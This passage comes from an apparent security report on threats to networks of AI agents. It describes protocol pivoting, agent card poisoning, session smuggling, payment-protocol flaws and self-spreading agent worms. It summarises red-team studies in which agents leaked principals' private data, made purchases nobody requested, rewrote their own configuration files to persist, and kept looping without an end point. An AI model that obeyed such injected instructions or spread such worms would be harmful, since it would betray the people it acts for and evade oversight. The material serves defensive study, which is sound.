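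A narrower version of Pillar's claim is more plausible. The ADK case may be the first published one in which a live project's settings let a publicly accessible agent start a more privileged one. The only known attacks through this route were Pillar's demonstrations, so the case isn't evidence that criminals are doing this, and a company estimating how often such attacks happen shouldn't count it. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated database entry, nevertheless classes the case as an incident on the grounds that the harm was "not merely potential".

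### Protocol pivoting

The independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls a version of this path "protocol pivoting". Mohiuddin's May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and reaches capabilities available only through another. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in an MCP tool's response. The agent that reads it could then pass the instruction over A2A to a second agent, which accepts it as an internal task.

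The preprint also covers the opposite direction, in which a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to reach tools behind MCP. In another scenario, text an agent receives through one protocol changes what it does through another.

Mohiuddin later demonstrated attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* on the Russian technology site iXBT. Two of the flaws have public severity scores on a 0-to-10 scale.

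The more severe one, with a score of 8, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. Lutra Security's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) reproduces the official record, which credits Mohiuddin. The toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker who could influence part of a web address could make it send requests to internal services that the attacker couldn't reach. This attack, called server-side request forgery, is another confused deputy problem because an outsider uses the server's access to the internal network. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026). Infobae reports that Google fixed it by restricting which network addresses the toolbox can contact.

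The flaw in Rapid7's tool scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. A public list, *Rapid7 — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, has an entry with that score dated 25 September, for a bulk-export MCP tool in which an attacker could alter the query that checked an export's status.

Neither entry mentions a second agent. To exploit Google's flaw, an attacker, or a prompt containing malicious data, only had to supply the address. The scores therefore measure how serious the flaws in the two tools were, not how easily an instruction passes from one agent to another. The flaws are a reason for a threat model to include a check that the tools are up to date. The pivot from one protocol to another also belongs in the threat model as a plausible path, but there is less evidence for it than the list of famous organisations suggests.

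Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec thinks that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. Some vendors also use that name for similar flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) describes an MCP server that could send login credentials to an attacker's address, and its title attributes the leak to prompt injection. Meged disagrees with this emphasis. In the coding agents Meged tested, prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism", and the vulnerabilities were in how the software around the model decided what to trust.

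Vervier seems right that the attack isn't new, since it starts with prompt injection and ends with a confused deputy, both familiar problems. But a team that calls the whole attack prompt injection might repair only the first agent. A better filter there would reduce the number of malicious requests, while the second agent would still accept any that got through. Google's repair to its toolbox works no matter how the malicious address got there.

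### A rule for reviewers

The error in these designs is to treat a sender's identity as permission. Whether a request deserves to succeed also depends on who caused it, and that could be anybody whose text the sender has read. A reviewer can check for the error with this rule:

Checking an agent's identity doesn't protect an action in another system if someone who isn't allowed to start that action directly can write text the agent reads. Defenders can find these cases by listing, for each action the agent can start, everyone who can write text it reads, and checking whether each of them is allowed to start the action directly.

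| System | Who can write text the agent reads | What they could start | Allowed directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ADK repository | Anyone with a GitHub account | A code-fixing job with the project's credentials | No |
| Costello's ServiceNow test | Any user who can file a ticket | A copy of a restricted ticket | No |
| The dealership | Any buyer or buyer's assistant | Approval of a price below $31,000 | No |
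| The hotel and the expense claim | Anyone who knows the employee's email address | A payment of up to $500 | No |

Better proof of identity doesn't stop an attacker from borrowing an agent's authority. Google has published a demonstration of a customer service agent that issues refunds and signs every change it makes to the database. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a test in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. If the agent obeyed, its signature on the refund would be valid. The signature would show which agent made the change and expose anyone who altered the record later. Google's design uses a separate gateway with fixed transaction limits to stop the refund.

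The error can also occur inside a single agent, between the model and its tools. At a security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. The software accepted data that looked like a tool request from the model without checking that the model had produced it. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that in several cases the model never ran, so its instructions and content filters couldn't block the requests. In AWS's managed service, a logged-in user could write a tool request into a message and the software would carry it out. All three companies have released fixes, but AWS's open-source Strands code still contained a similar shortcut on 5 August. The shortcut is dangerous only in applications that let untrusted callers supply or alter structured messages.

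Many useful agents will fail the rule. For example, an assistant that reads email and books meetings fails because a stranger can email it but can't edit its user's calendar. The company may decide that an unwanted meeting is a tolerable risk. For more harmful actions, the receiving system needs to check more than the agent's identity. Pillar recommends an authorisation signal that untrusted text can't generate. In the ADK repository, that could have been a button that only a logged-in human maintainer could press. Limits on what one agent can delegate to another would also help.

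### When a personal agent has an employee's login

An employer whose staff connect personal agents to their work accounts is in much the same position as the ADK maintainers. The employee's agent reads messages from strangers, as the triage agent did, and writes from an account that other company systems trust, like the adk-bot account. Suppose the employee in the hotel example also manages supplier records. A message in her private mailbox, apparently from a supplier, asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. Her agent passes the request to her employer's purchasing agent. The purchasing agent would reject this request from a stranger, but it accepts changes from her, and her agent is using her real login.

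This example is an inference from the published cases, not a reported attack. The ServiceNow finding makes it more worrying. If her personal agent signed in as her and started a conversation with company agents that work like Now Assist, those agents would run with her permissions. If she were an administrator, one misleading email to her personal agent could expose records across the company.

Developer tools already combine a personal login with text from outsiders. Pluto Security examined the official MCP server for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The server holds a user's personal access token, which can start builds and undo releases. A language model fills in the details of each request, using text that may come from a stranger's bug report.

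The employer would also find the problem harder to fix than Google did. Google's maintainers had set up adk-bot themselves and could delete its workflows, but an employer may not even know about the employee's agent. Pillar's advice to give each agent a separate identity would let the purchasing agent treat the personal agent more cautiously than it treats the employee, but the employer can't apply that advice to an agent that signs in with the employee's password.

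Human approval can also fail here. Costello recommends that users approve powerful actions before agents carry them out, which works if a person is at the keyboard. But if the personal agent is operating the employee's account, the approval request could appear on a page the agent controls, and the agent could approve the change of bank details itself. The employer would need to require a form of approval that the agent can't give, for instance by having the employee touch a physical security key.

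## Attacks through discovery, identity and agent protocols

The agents in Google's repository and in ServiceNow's software each worked for a single organisation, which had decided in advance which agents could work together. The car buyer's assistant has to find and deal with unfamiliar agents, and the A2A protocol is designed for this. More than 150 organisations now support the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it.

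### An A2A exchange from discovery to completion

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides an exchange into six stages. The buyer's assistant first downloads the dealership's agent card from a fixed path on its website. The card gives the sales agent's address, its skills and the login it requires. The assistant gets a credential outside A2A, for example by having the buyer log in, and includes it in every request. It then sends a message, and the sales agent either replies at once or opens a task. During the task, the sales agent can send updates, ask for more information or request another login. The task ends in success, failure, cancellation or rejection.

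| Stage | What the protocol can verify | What one side only asserts | Text that reaches a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The card came from the dealership's web domain | The sales agent's skills and quality | The card's name, description and skills |
| Authentication | The caller has a valid credential | Whom the caller is acting for, unless the credential belongs to that person | Normally none |
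| First message | The same credential | The reason for the request | The message |
| Work on the task | The updates come from the same server | What the sales agent is actually doing | Updates and partial results |
| Interruption | The question comes from the same server | Why the sales agent needs the information or login | The question and the answer |
| Completion | The result comes from the same server | That the result is true and complete | The result |

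The checks cover servers and credentials, while the attacks in earlier sections mostly worked through the text in the last column.

### What the specifications require

Protocol specifications distinguish between what developers must, should and may do. The A2A column below mostly follows version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
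| Required | Encrypt traffic in production; check credentials on every request if the card demands a login; show callers only the tasks they may see | If a server uses MCP's authorisation rules, accept only tokens issued for that server and never forward them to another service |
| Recommended | Check the other server's certificate; check the card's signature if it has one | Use the authorisation rules on servers reached over the web; let a person refuse tool calls |
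| Left to implementers | Whether to demand a login or sign the card; how to decide what a caller may do | Whether to use authorisation at all; how to ask for approval |

MCP's ban on forwarding tokens makes confused deputy attacks harder, because a token sent to one server shouldn't work at another. Neither protocol can stop a model from following an instruction in a card or a tool description. Another major revision of MCP was under review in mid-2026, so a team should check which version its software follows.

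### Cards that attack before the first message

To choose between dealerships, the assistant's software may put the text of their cards into the model's input. A dishonest dealership can write instructions in its card to influence the assistant before the two agents exchange a message. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates such an attack. According to Semiconductor Engineering's reprint of the article, the agent that read the card sent a user's booking and payment card data to an outside address.

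*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) studies this step in detail. Its threat model assumes that the agent choosing a partner is sound and treats every card as untrusted. An attacker can cheaply register a domain and publish a malicious card. The attacker can also break into a real provider's website and replace its card, which is harder but exploits any trust the provider has earned.

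The researchers list ten kinds of manipulation. Some use injected instructions or inflated claims to try to get the assistant to choose the agent, while others target the software that checks cards. Some misdescribe what the agent does, such as by listing several harmless skills that become dangerous when combined. The rest help a bad card pass inspection by using look-alike characters, long padding, misleading addresses or missing fields.

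The researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled the cards independently and settled their few disagreements, rating 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for agents to recommend its own cryptocurrency analysis agent first. That is closer to dishonest advertising than to theft, so there is little sign yet of serious attacks through public cards. The search would have missed cards that require a login.

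The proposed defence, SecCard, checks a card before the assistant's model reads it. It confirms that the required fields are present, uses fixed rules to detect warning signs such as hidden characters, and has a separate language model judge the card's meaning. That model has no tools or memory, so a malicious instruction in the card can do little to it beyond causing a wrong judgement.

The study measured how well the judge detects bad cards, not how often a bad card would fool a working assistant. For the main test, the researchers made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards, one for every kind of manipulation. They also ran the judges on the 310 real cards.

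| Judge | Manipulations detected in 600 altered cards | Benign real cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 14.9% |

The paper's headline result for GPT-5.5 includes a 1.7% false alarm rate alongside the 97.0%, but the false alarm rate comes from one error on the 60 unaltered cards. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. That would be tolerable if a person reviewed the flagged cards, but less so if the software rejected them automatically.

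The test attacks also didn't adapt to the judge, though a real attacker's could. And a dealership with an accurate card can still run a malicious agent.

### Extra instructions inside a session

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a remote research agent over A2A. Before delivering the news, the research agent asked a series of apparently harmless questions, and the assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research agent got the assistant to buy 10 shares the user hadn't asked for.

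The session's state, the record the agents keep of the exchange so far, makes this easier. Because the task is still open, a question from the research agent looks like part of the work. The research agent can also use each answer to choose its next question, and spread a suspicious request over several messages. A filter that examines each message separately may miss the pattern. The user would probably miss it too, since a typical chat window shows only the final answer.

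Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in A2A and had not seen it used in a real attack. The technique could work over any protocol that lets agents hold a long conversation. Unit 42 thinks MCP is less exposed because its servers usually handle each tool call separately and don't use a model. But an attacker could build an MCP server that uses a model to write its answers.

Lotfi and colleagues found a way for one client to enter another client's session. A2A groups related tasks under a context ID, which an agent can use to remember a conversation. The specification restricts access to tasks but doesn't say who owns a context. A second buyer's assistant could therefore open a new task with the dealership under the first buyer's context ID, and a sales agent that complied with the specification could answer using what the first buyer had said about her budget. The second buyer's messages would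 also enter the shared history and could distort later answers to the first.

The intruder would need to know the context ID, which is hard to guess if it is long and random. But developers may not treat it as a secret, and it could end up in a log. The specification has a general rule against revealing resources to callers who aren't authorised to see them. A developer could reasonably apply that rule to contexts by tying each one to the account that created it, and a reviewer should ask whether the developer has done this.

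This was one of 11 weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues confirmed. They used language models to turn the specification into a diagram of 37 states, then searched it for attacks in which every participant follows the rules and turns on every optional safeguard. The automated search accepted 16 candidates. The researchers rejected four because existing rules prevent them and one because it was a duplicate. The 11 are gaps in the specification, so a compliant system may allow them, but the findings don't show that any particular product does. The others include a client that keeps receiving updates after losing its access and a task that can wait forever for an answer. The A2A maintainers are working with the researchers on the two they consider most severe.

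### Attacks on agentic commerce platforms

Some attacks work without influencing a model. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, calls an attack structural if it can succeed whatever model the agent uses, and semantic if its success depends on the model. The study covers CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and their payments; uAgents, a Fetch.ai framework whose agents find one another through a registry; and Google's sample code for its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

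Louck considers three adversaries:

- **A rogue service** controls an agent, marketplace or registry that others rely on. When CoralOS hires an agent from another server, it asks that server where to send the payment. In Louck's test, a malicious server gave the attacker's address and CoralOS accepted it without any check.
- **A network observer** can read traffic or logs. In CoralOS, an agent's secret appeared in the logs within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session, and anyone who copied it could take over the agent's connection.
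- **A concurrent attacker** sends several requests at once. A server may check that a payment token is unused and mark it as used a moment later, so two requests can both pass the check. With two server processes, this led to double spending in 30 to 57% of trials, and in all of them when Louck synchronised the requests.

The study reports 33 vulnerabilities: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. It reports a 100% success rate for the structural attacks it measured on running systems, which is to be expected because Louck defines structural attacks as ones that can be made to work every time. Only about a third of the findings come from running systems, and the rest come from code analysis. The total counts a chain of three other findings as a separate vulnerability, and includes a uAgents bug that can lock owners out of their wallets without any attacker. No real money moved in the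 tests.

Some of the attacks also require a powerful adversary. To replace the listings in CoralOS's marketplace, for example, an outsider would have to take over the marketplace or redirect internet traffic meant for it.

Louck tested the platform and the models separately. The first test used a marketplace listing with a false instruction telling agents to send payments to the attacker, and the CoralOS platform accepted it every time. Louck then gave similar instructions to eight models, with 180 trials each. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's address every time, Mistral Large 99% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 10% of trials, while Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. A more resistant model therefore helps against a false listing, but not when the payment software gets the wrong address directly from a malicious server.

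Louck's defence, PCAT, is a program that sits between agents and commerce services. It requires signed answers from registries, checks that a payment address belongs to the identity claiming it, blocks forged web requests, handles payments one at a time and limits who can call sensitive tools. In tests, it stopped the attacks it was built to block, except for secrets in web addresses, which it can only warn about. It raised no false alarms on 10,000 harmless requests.

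PCAT can't detect 14 of the vulnerabilities, because they occur in places such as file storage or a platform's internal code. Its signature check also depends on registries signing their responses, and it lets unverified payment addresses through if there is no system for looking up identities. A company could use the other three protections straight away.

Google's reward programme declined the AP2 reports. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not responded by late July, although a newer version of CoralOS fixes one of the flaws. Louck scheduled the release of the full exploit code for 4 October 2026, so companies using these platforms should assume that attackers can get it.

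### What a valid signature proves

To sign a card, its publisher uses a private key to compute a short value from the card's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed those contents and that nobody has changed them since. AG2's *card signing* explains that the signature still protects the card after a registry has stored it and passed it on, whereas an encrypted connection protects it only in transit.

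A2A makes signing cards optional, and clients should check a signature if there is one, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. A signature can include a web address for the public key, so an impostor could sign a fake dealership card and point to the impostor's own key. The signature would be valid, but it would show only that the impostor signed the card. The client therefore needs to get the dealership's key from a source it already trusts.

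Signing a card with a trusted key doesn't make its contents true or safe. The dealership can sign a card that exaggerates its warranty or contains an injected instruction. A2A's standard signature covers the card, while a credential identifies the sender of each request. Signing each message as well wouldn't expose a hijacked assistant, just as the signature in Google's refund demonstration wouldn't expose a bad refund. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a related problem in which an agent with a broad credential authenticates correctly but has access to far more than its task needs.

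A signature from the buyer herself would be better evidence of what she wanted. AP2 uses this idea by recording the user's intent, the cart and the payment in separate signed documents, which together should trace a purchase back to the user's request. A buyer who signs a document naming the car, the price and the seller has clearly approved that purchase. But if she signs only a general instruction to buy a reliable sedan for under $35,000, a manipulated assistant can still choose a bad car within those terms.

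The software also has to enforce the rules in the documents. Louck found that AP2's specification doesn't enforce limits on who may receive a payment, or ensure that a signed message is recent and not a copy of an old one. In the Python sample code, a certificate check could pass even when the operator had listed no trusted authorities.

It is even harder to prove what the buyer wanted when a request passes through several agents. Suppose her assistant hires a broker's agent, which hires a lender's agent. Under A2A, each agent verifies only the agent that contacted it directly. If the lender's agent asks for access to the buyer's bank account, the request comes back through the broker and appears to the buyer to come from her own assistant. A2A gives neither her nor the bank a way to see who first asked or why, and a dishonest broker could keep the credential she supplies and reuse it. Lotfi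 and colleagues propose a signed record of the whole chain and credentials that only the intended recipient can use. Until A2A includes something similar, the assistant could refuse to pass on a login request unless it can establish which agent made the request.

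## Attacks that spread through a network of agents

In the attacks described so far, the attacker picked a target and reached it directly or through another agent. An attacker can also write a message that gets each agent that receives it to forward it to other agents. The attacker then has to reach only one agent and doesn't need to know who the later victims will be.

Researchers call such a message an agent worm, after computer worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer. The idea dates from 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) credits two projects with establishing it. Morris II spread self-copying prompts among AI email assistants, and Prompt Infection, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, passed malicious instructions directly from one agent to another.

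### The condition for spreading

A message spreads only if an agent reads it, acts on it, can reach other agents and passes it on. How far it spreads depends on its reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology. Here it means the average number of new agents that each affected agent causes to pass the message on. Each round of forwarding tends to affect more agents than the last while this number is above one, and the outbreak dies out if it stays below one.

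The simplest estimate is:

reproduction number = agents contacted × chance of converting each one

Suppose an affected agent contacts five others before somebody resets it, and each contact has a 30% chance of success. The reproduction number is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. An outbreak that starts with one agent would affect about 58 new agents in the tenth round and about 3,300 in the twentieth. If a better defence halves the chance to 15%, the reproduction number falls to 0.75, and an outbreak affects only four agents on average, including the first. A defence that fails 15% of the time could therefore be enough to stop a worm, even though it looks weak against a single attack.

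*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition as a number of contacts. If the chance of conversion is p, a message tends to spread when agents interact with more than 1/p others. When p is 30%, that means four or more others.

The formula leaves out a lot:

- **Overlapping contacts.** In a channel with 20 agents, later messages mostly reach agents that already have the worm, so growth slows.
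- **Luck.** In the example, the first agent has a 17% chance of converting nobody (0.7^5), which would end the outbreak at once.
- **Changes to the message.** Agents often reword what they pass on, which can weaken the instructions.
- **Delay.** Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes an experiment with 80 agents in eight small virtual worlds. Agents returned to a malicious address in their memory about 46 hours after the attack, so an early check could have missed the danger.
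- **Damage.** A worm with a reproduction number of 0.5 can still do serious harm if its second victim handles the payroll.

### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. They posted in a forum, exchanged private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, and many had interacted with one another for weeks. The post doesn't break down the results by model, so readers can't tell whether the newer models resisted the attacks better.

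In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message that presented data theft as a relay game. The agent was to send back its principal's private wallet data, choose another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals.

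The worm reached every agent in the group, but it couldn't have caused a growing outbreak. Each agent had to choose only one new target, so the reproduction number could not exceed one. An attacker could instead ask each agent to choose several targets, although the test doesn't show how many agents would comply in a larger group. A worm can also do harm after it runs out of new victims, as the cost of the model calls shows.

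The second attack spread even though the agents that saw it had no instructions to forward it. The attacker got a trusted agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The platform restricted some tools for agents with low scores, so the accused agent could lose access to those tools through a campaign like this.

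In the third attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the victim about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five real contacts, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". The agents that complied tried to verify the claim, but they asked accounts that the attacker controlled.

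In the fourth attack, the attacker hid their role by using one agent to question another. The attacker told the first agent that it was an "onboarding buddy" for the second and should report on that agent's setup. The first agent then wrote a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The second agent could not see that the attacker was behind the questions, so tracing such an attack requires records from more than one agent.

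Some agents also became more careful during the tests. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research does not say how much less successful the attacks became. The false accusation also took the form of a security warning and spread through the same forum. A company that relies on its agents to warn one another would need a way to check the warnings. In the experiment Techno-Science describes, some agents recognised malicious content, warned their neighbours and then kept interacting with it.

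### Worms that survive a restart

An agent on Microsoft's platform kept its history from one activation to the next. Many agents instead start each session with an empty conversation and load their instructions and memories from files. If a worm gets into one of those files, it can return in every session.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first titled *ClawWorm*) tested this on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. The worm got an agent to add a startup task, and a rule to send the worm to other agents during ordinary conversation, to a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, where success meant that the worm stayed in the file, carried out its task after a restart and then sent itself on.

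The worm's success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. None of the five models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Allowing the worm up to three attempts on each victim raised its success rate, from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The worm's spread also depended on its route, which could be a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or text that one agent sent to another. The researchers measured how far it got in chains of up to five further agents.

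| Route | Success rate across the five models | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Marketplace add-on | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Agents rewrote direct messages as they passed them on, so an order from a "coordinator" could become a suggestion from a peer. This limited the spread, but an attacker can avoid the problem by sending a link to a web page or an add-on, whose content stays the same however many agents pass on the link.

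Zhang and colleagues estimate the worm's reproduction number by multiplying an assumed five contacts by the measured success rate, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi. These figures cover one round of contacts, so an agent that kept the worm for several rounds could infect more agents.

They then modelled 40,000 agents that mix evenly, with people cleaning some of the affected agents each round. When people cleaned 5% per round, the worm settled in 95 to 97% of the agents. When they cleaned half, it remained in 37 to 58%, because cleaned agents could catch it again. Real outbreaks would probably be slower because other messages would compete for the agents' attention, people might notice odd requests, and many owners change the default settings. The model is less reliable as a forecast of how many agents a real worm would reach than as evidence that cleaning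 agents one at a time may not work.

OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm completely. It confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, so changes to the configuration file disappear when the session ends. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the worm from carrying out its task, but the worm still spread at nearly its usual rate because spreading required only file changes and messages. An infected agent would then look normal to a monitor that watches only for harmful commands.

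The researchers found 50 configuration files on GitHub that people were using or had used, and none had the container setting turned on. People who publish their configuration may not be typical, but a company shouldn't assume that its employees have turned it on.

### Crossing from one platform to another

Zha and Wang asked in May 2026 whether a worm needs to be built for a particular platform. They studied three open-source agent systems, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. Their analysis tool searched the systems' code and found 31 places where an agent could save text that would later return to the model's input. They also used language models to rewrite the worm until its instructions survived summarising and paraphrasing.

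In each system, a single message spread the worm through a chain of three agents with no further human action. In another three-agent chain, the worm crossed between systems through a shared messaging channel without being modified. The worm typically stayed in a file that the agent read during scheduled check-ins, and the agent sent it to the channel at the next check-in. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the worm to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. This is the borrowed-authority attack described earlier, except that the worm reaches the more powerful agent on its own.

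The study shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Zha and Wang tested only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old and fairly small models. They report 100% compliance for each but don't state how many trials they ran.

Their defence, RTW-A, tracks where text came from. The agent's software labels every file that contains text from outsiders, or text the model wrote after reading outsiders' text. It does not load a labelled file while the model can take high-risk actions. It also locks the main configuration files and admits new memories only if they fit a fixed format. Once the model has read an outside message, the software either blocks high-risk actions, including messages to other agents, or asks for approval for them.

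The researchers tried this defence on one system, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They also prove that if the software controls every relevant read and action and never loses a label, no worm can complete the cycle of saving itself, returning to the model and triggering a harmful action. The proof is useful because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But much of a personal agent's work is reading outside messages and answering them. If each answer needs approval, the user may start to approve everything, including actions triggered by a worm. Zha and Wang say ordinary work continued under the defence, but they haven't yet published how much it slows the agents down.

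### How much a warning helps

Papadopoulos and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied messages that spread by persuasion. They used a language model to improve the messages over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so a message could persist only in files.

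When an agent saved the message in the file that holds its standing instructions, it converted the next agent 55% of the time. The rate fell to 17% when the message was in another file, mostly because the agent never brought it up. By the 1/p rule, an agent needs about two contacts to keep the message spreading if it is saved with the standing instructions, and about six if it is saved elsewhere.

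Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models aren't always safer. Agents with work to do spread the messages less than idle agents did, often because they moved on to their tasks without passing the messages on.

A short paragraph in the agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas was both the easiest defence to add and the most effective. It gave nearly total immunity, and some of the warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the message. Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written rules. Their strictest version, which told agents never to change their own configuration at an outsider's request, cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%.

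The two results don't necessarily conflict. The studies used different models, and Zhang's worm posed as routine setup instructions, which an agent warned about strange ideas might not recognize as a threat. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so companies should include one, but they shouldn't rely on it to make agents immune until they have tested it against a worm that looks like ordinary work.

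### Two agents that kept each other busy

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents real email accounts, storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

A researcher who owned neither agent asked the two to respond to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the text of a short novel, but nobody had set an end point. They also designed a coordination protocol, and one set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. A filter for worms wouldn't find a loop like this, because the loop needs no malicious text and doesn't spread to new agents.

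The researchers had first seen what looked like a loop by accident, and the owner shut one agent down in a panic. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Two earlier attempts to create a loop had mixed results. A conversation between the same two agents ended after about six minutes, while a task in which an agent monitored its own files left two programs running with no condition for stopping.

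The study also suggests that worms might not spread smoothly through real deployments. Scheduled tasks often failed, and people started most of the agents' actions, so a worm that waits for a scheduled check-in would have stalled on some agents. Software updates are likely to remove this accidental protection.

### Personal agents as links between networks

Suppose the employee from the hotel example belongs to a group chat for parents at her child's school. Several parents have added their agents, and hers reads the chat to keep track of dates. It also reads a project channel at work and posts updates there for her. Nobody else belongs to both groups, so her agent is the only connection between the other parents' agents and the company's.

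If a worm spreads among the parents' agents, her agent may save it as a note. At its next check-in, the agent could post the note in the project channel, where the company's agents would receive it from a colleague's account. The message would bypass the company's email filter. The worm could then spread further inside the company than it did at the school, because the company's agents may have more contacts and more reason to trust a colleague.

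Each additional link gives the worm another chance to cross. If five employees have agents like hers, and each agent independently has a 10% chance of carrying the worm across, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The products already allow such links. A dot, for example, can connect to both a private Gmail account and Slack.

None of these studies tested a private group joined to a company channel, so the example is an inference. The closest support is Zha and Wang's chain across platforms, which needed only a shared channel. They also note that developers designed many personal agents to take orders from one trusted person, but users now put them in groups where anyone can write.

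Papadopoulos and colleagues found some contrary evidence. In a test with six coding agents, they let the first affected agent contact only one other agent, which connected it to the rest. Messages that had spread well when every agent was within reach mostly failed to get past this link, although some got through. The researchers hadn't adapted the messages to that layout, but a real attacker might. A single link is therefore only a partial barrier, and a company's map should show which agents in its channels also read groups outside the company. The company will have to ask its employees about this, because it can't see their private chats.

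### Whether worms have spread outside tests

None of these studies reports an agent worm that spread successfully in the wild. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for one on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. When they built a local imitation of the site, their method failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instructions.

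Agents have used a shared public page to influence one another without anyone planting a worm. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes how OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki, some of which gave advice on getting around restrictions.

Attackers may also have had little reason to build a worm. On an open network like Moltbook, flooding the site with automated posts is easier, and where agents share a computer, taking over one agent may be enough. A worm is more useful when the attacker can't contact the target directly, as with a company's internal purchasing agent. Companies are adding such agents, and a worm could reach them through employees' personal agents.

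## What published threat-modelling frameworks cover and what they miss

A team that has never heard of agent worms wouldn't think to include them in its threat model. Published frameworks help by collecting threats that other people have already identified. But a company that relies on a framework will also miss whatever the framework omits, and the best-known frameworks mostly cover systems that the defender owns.

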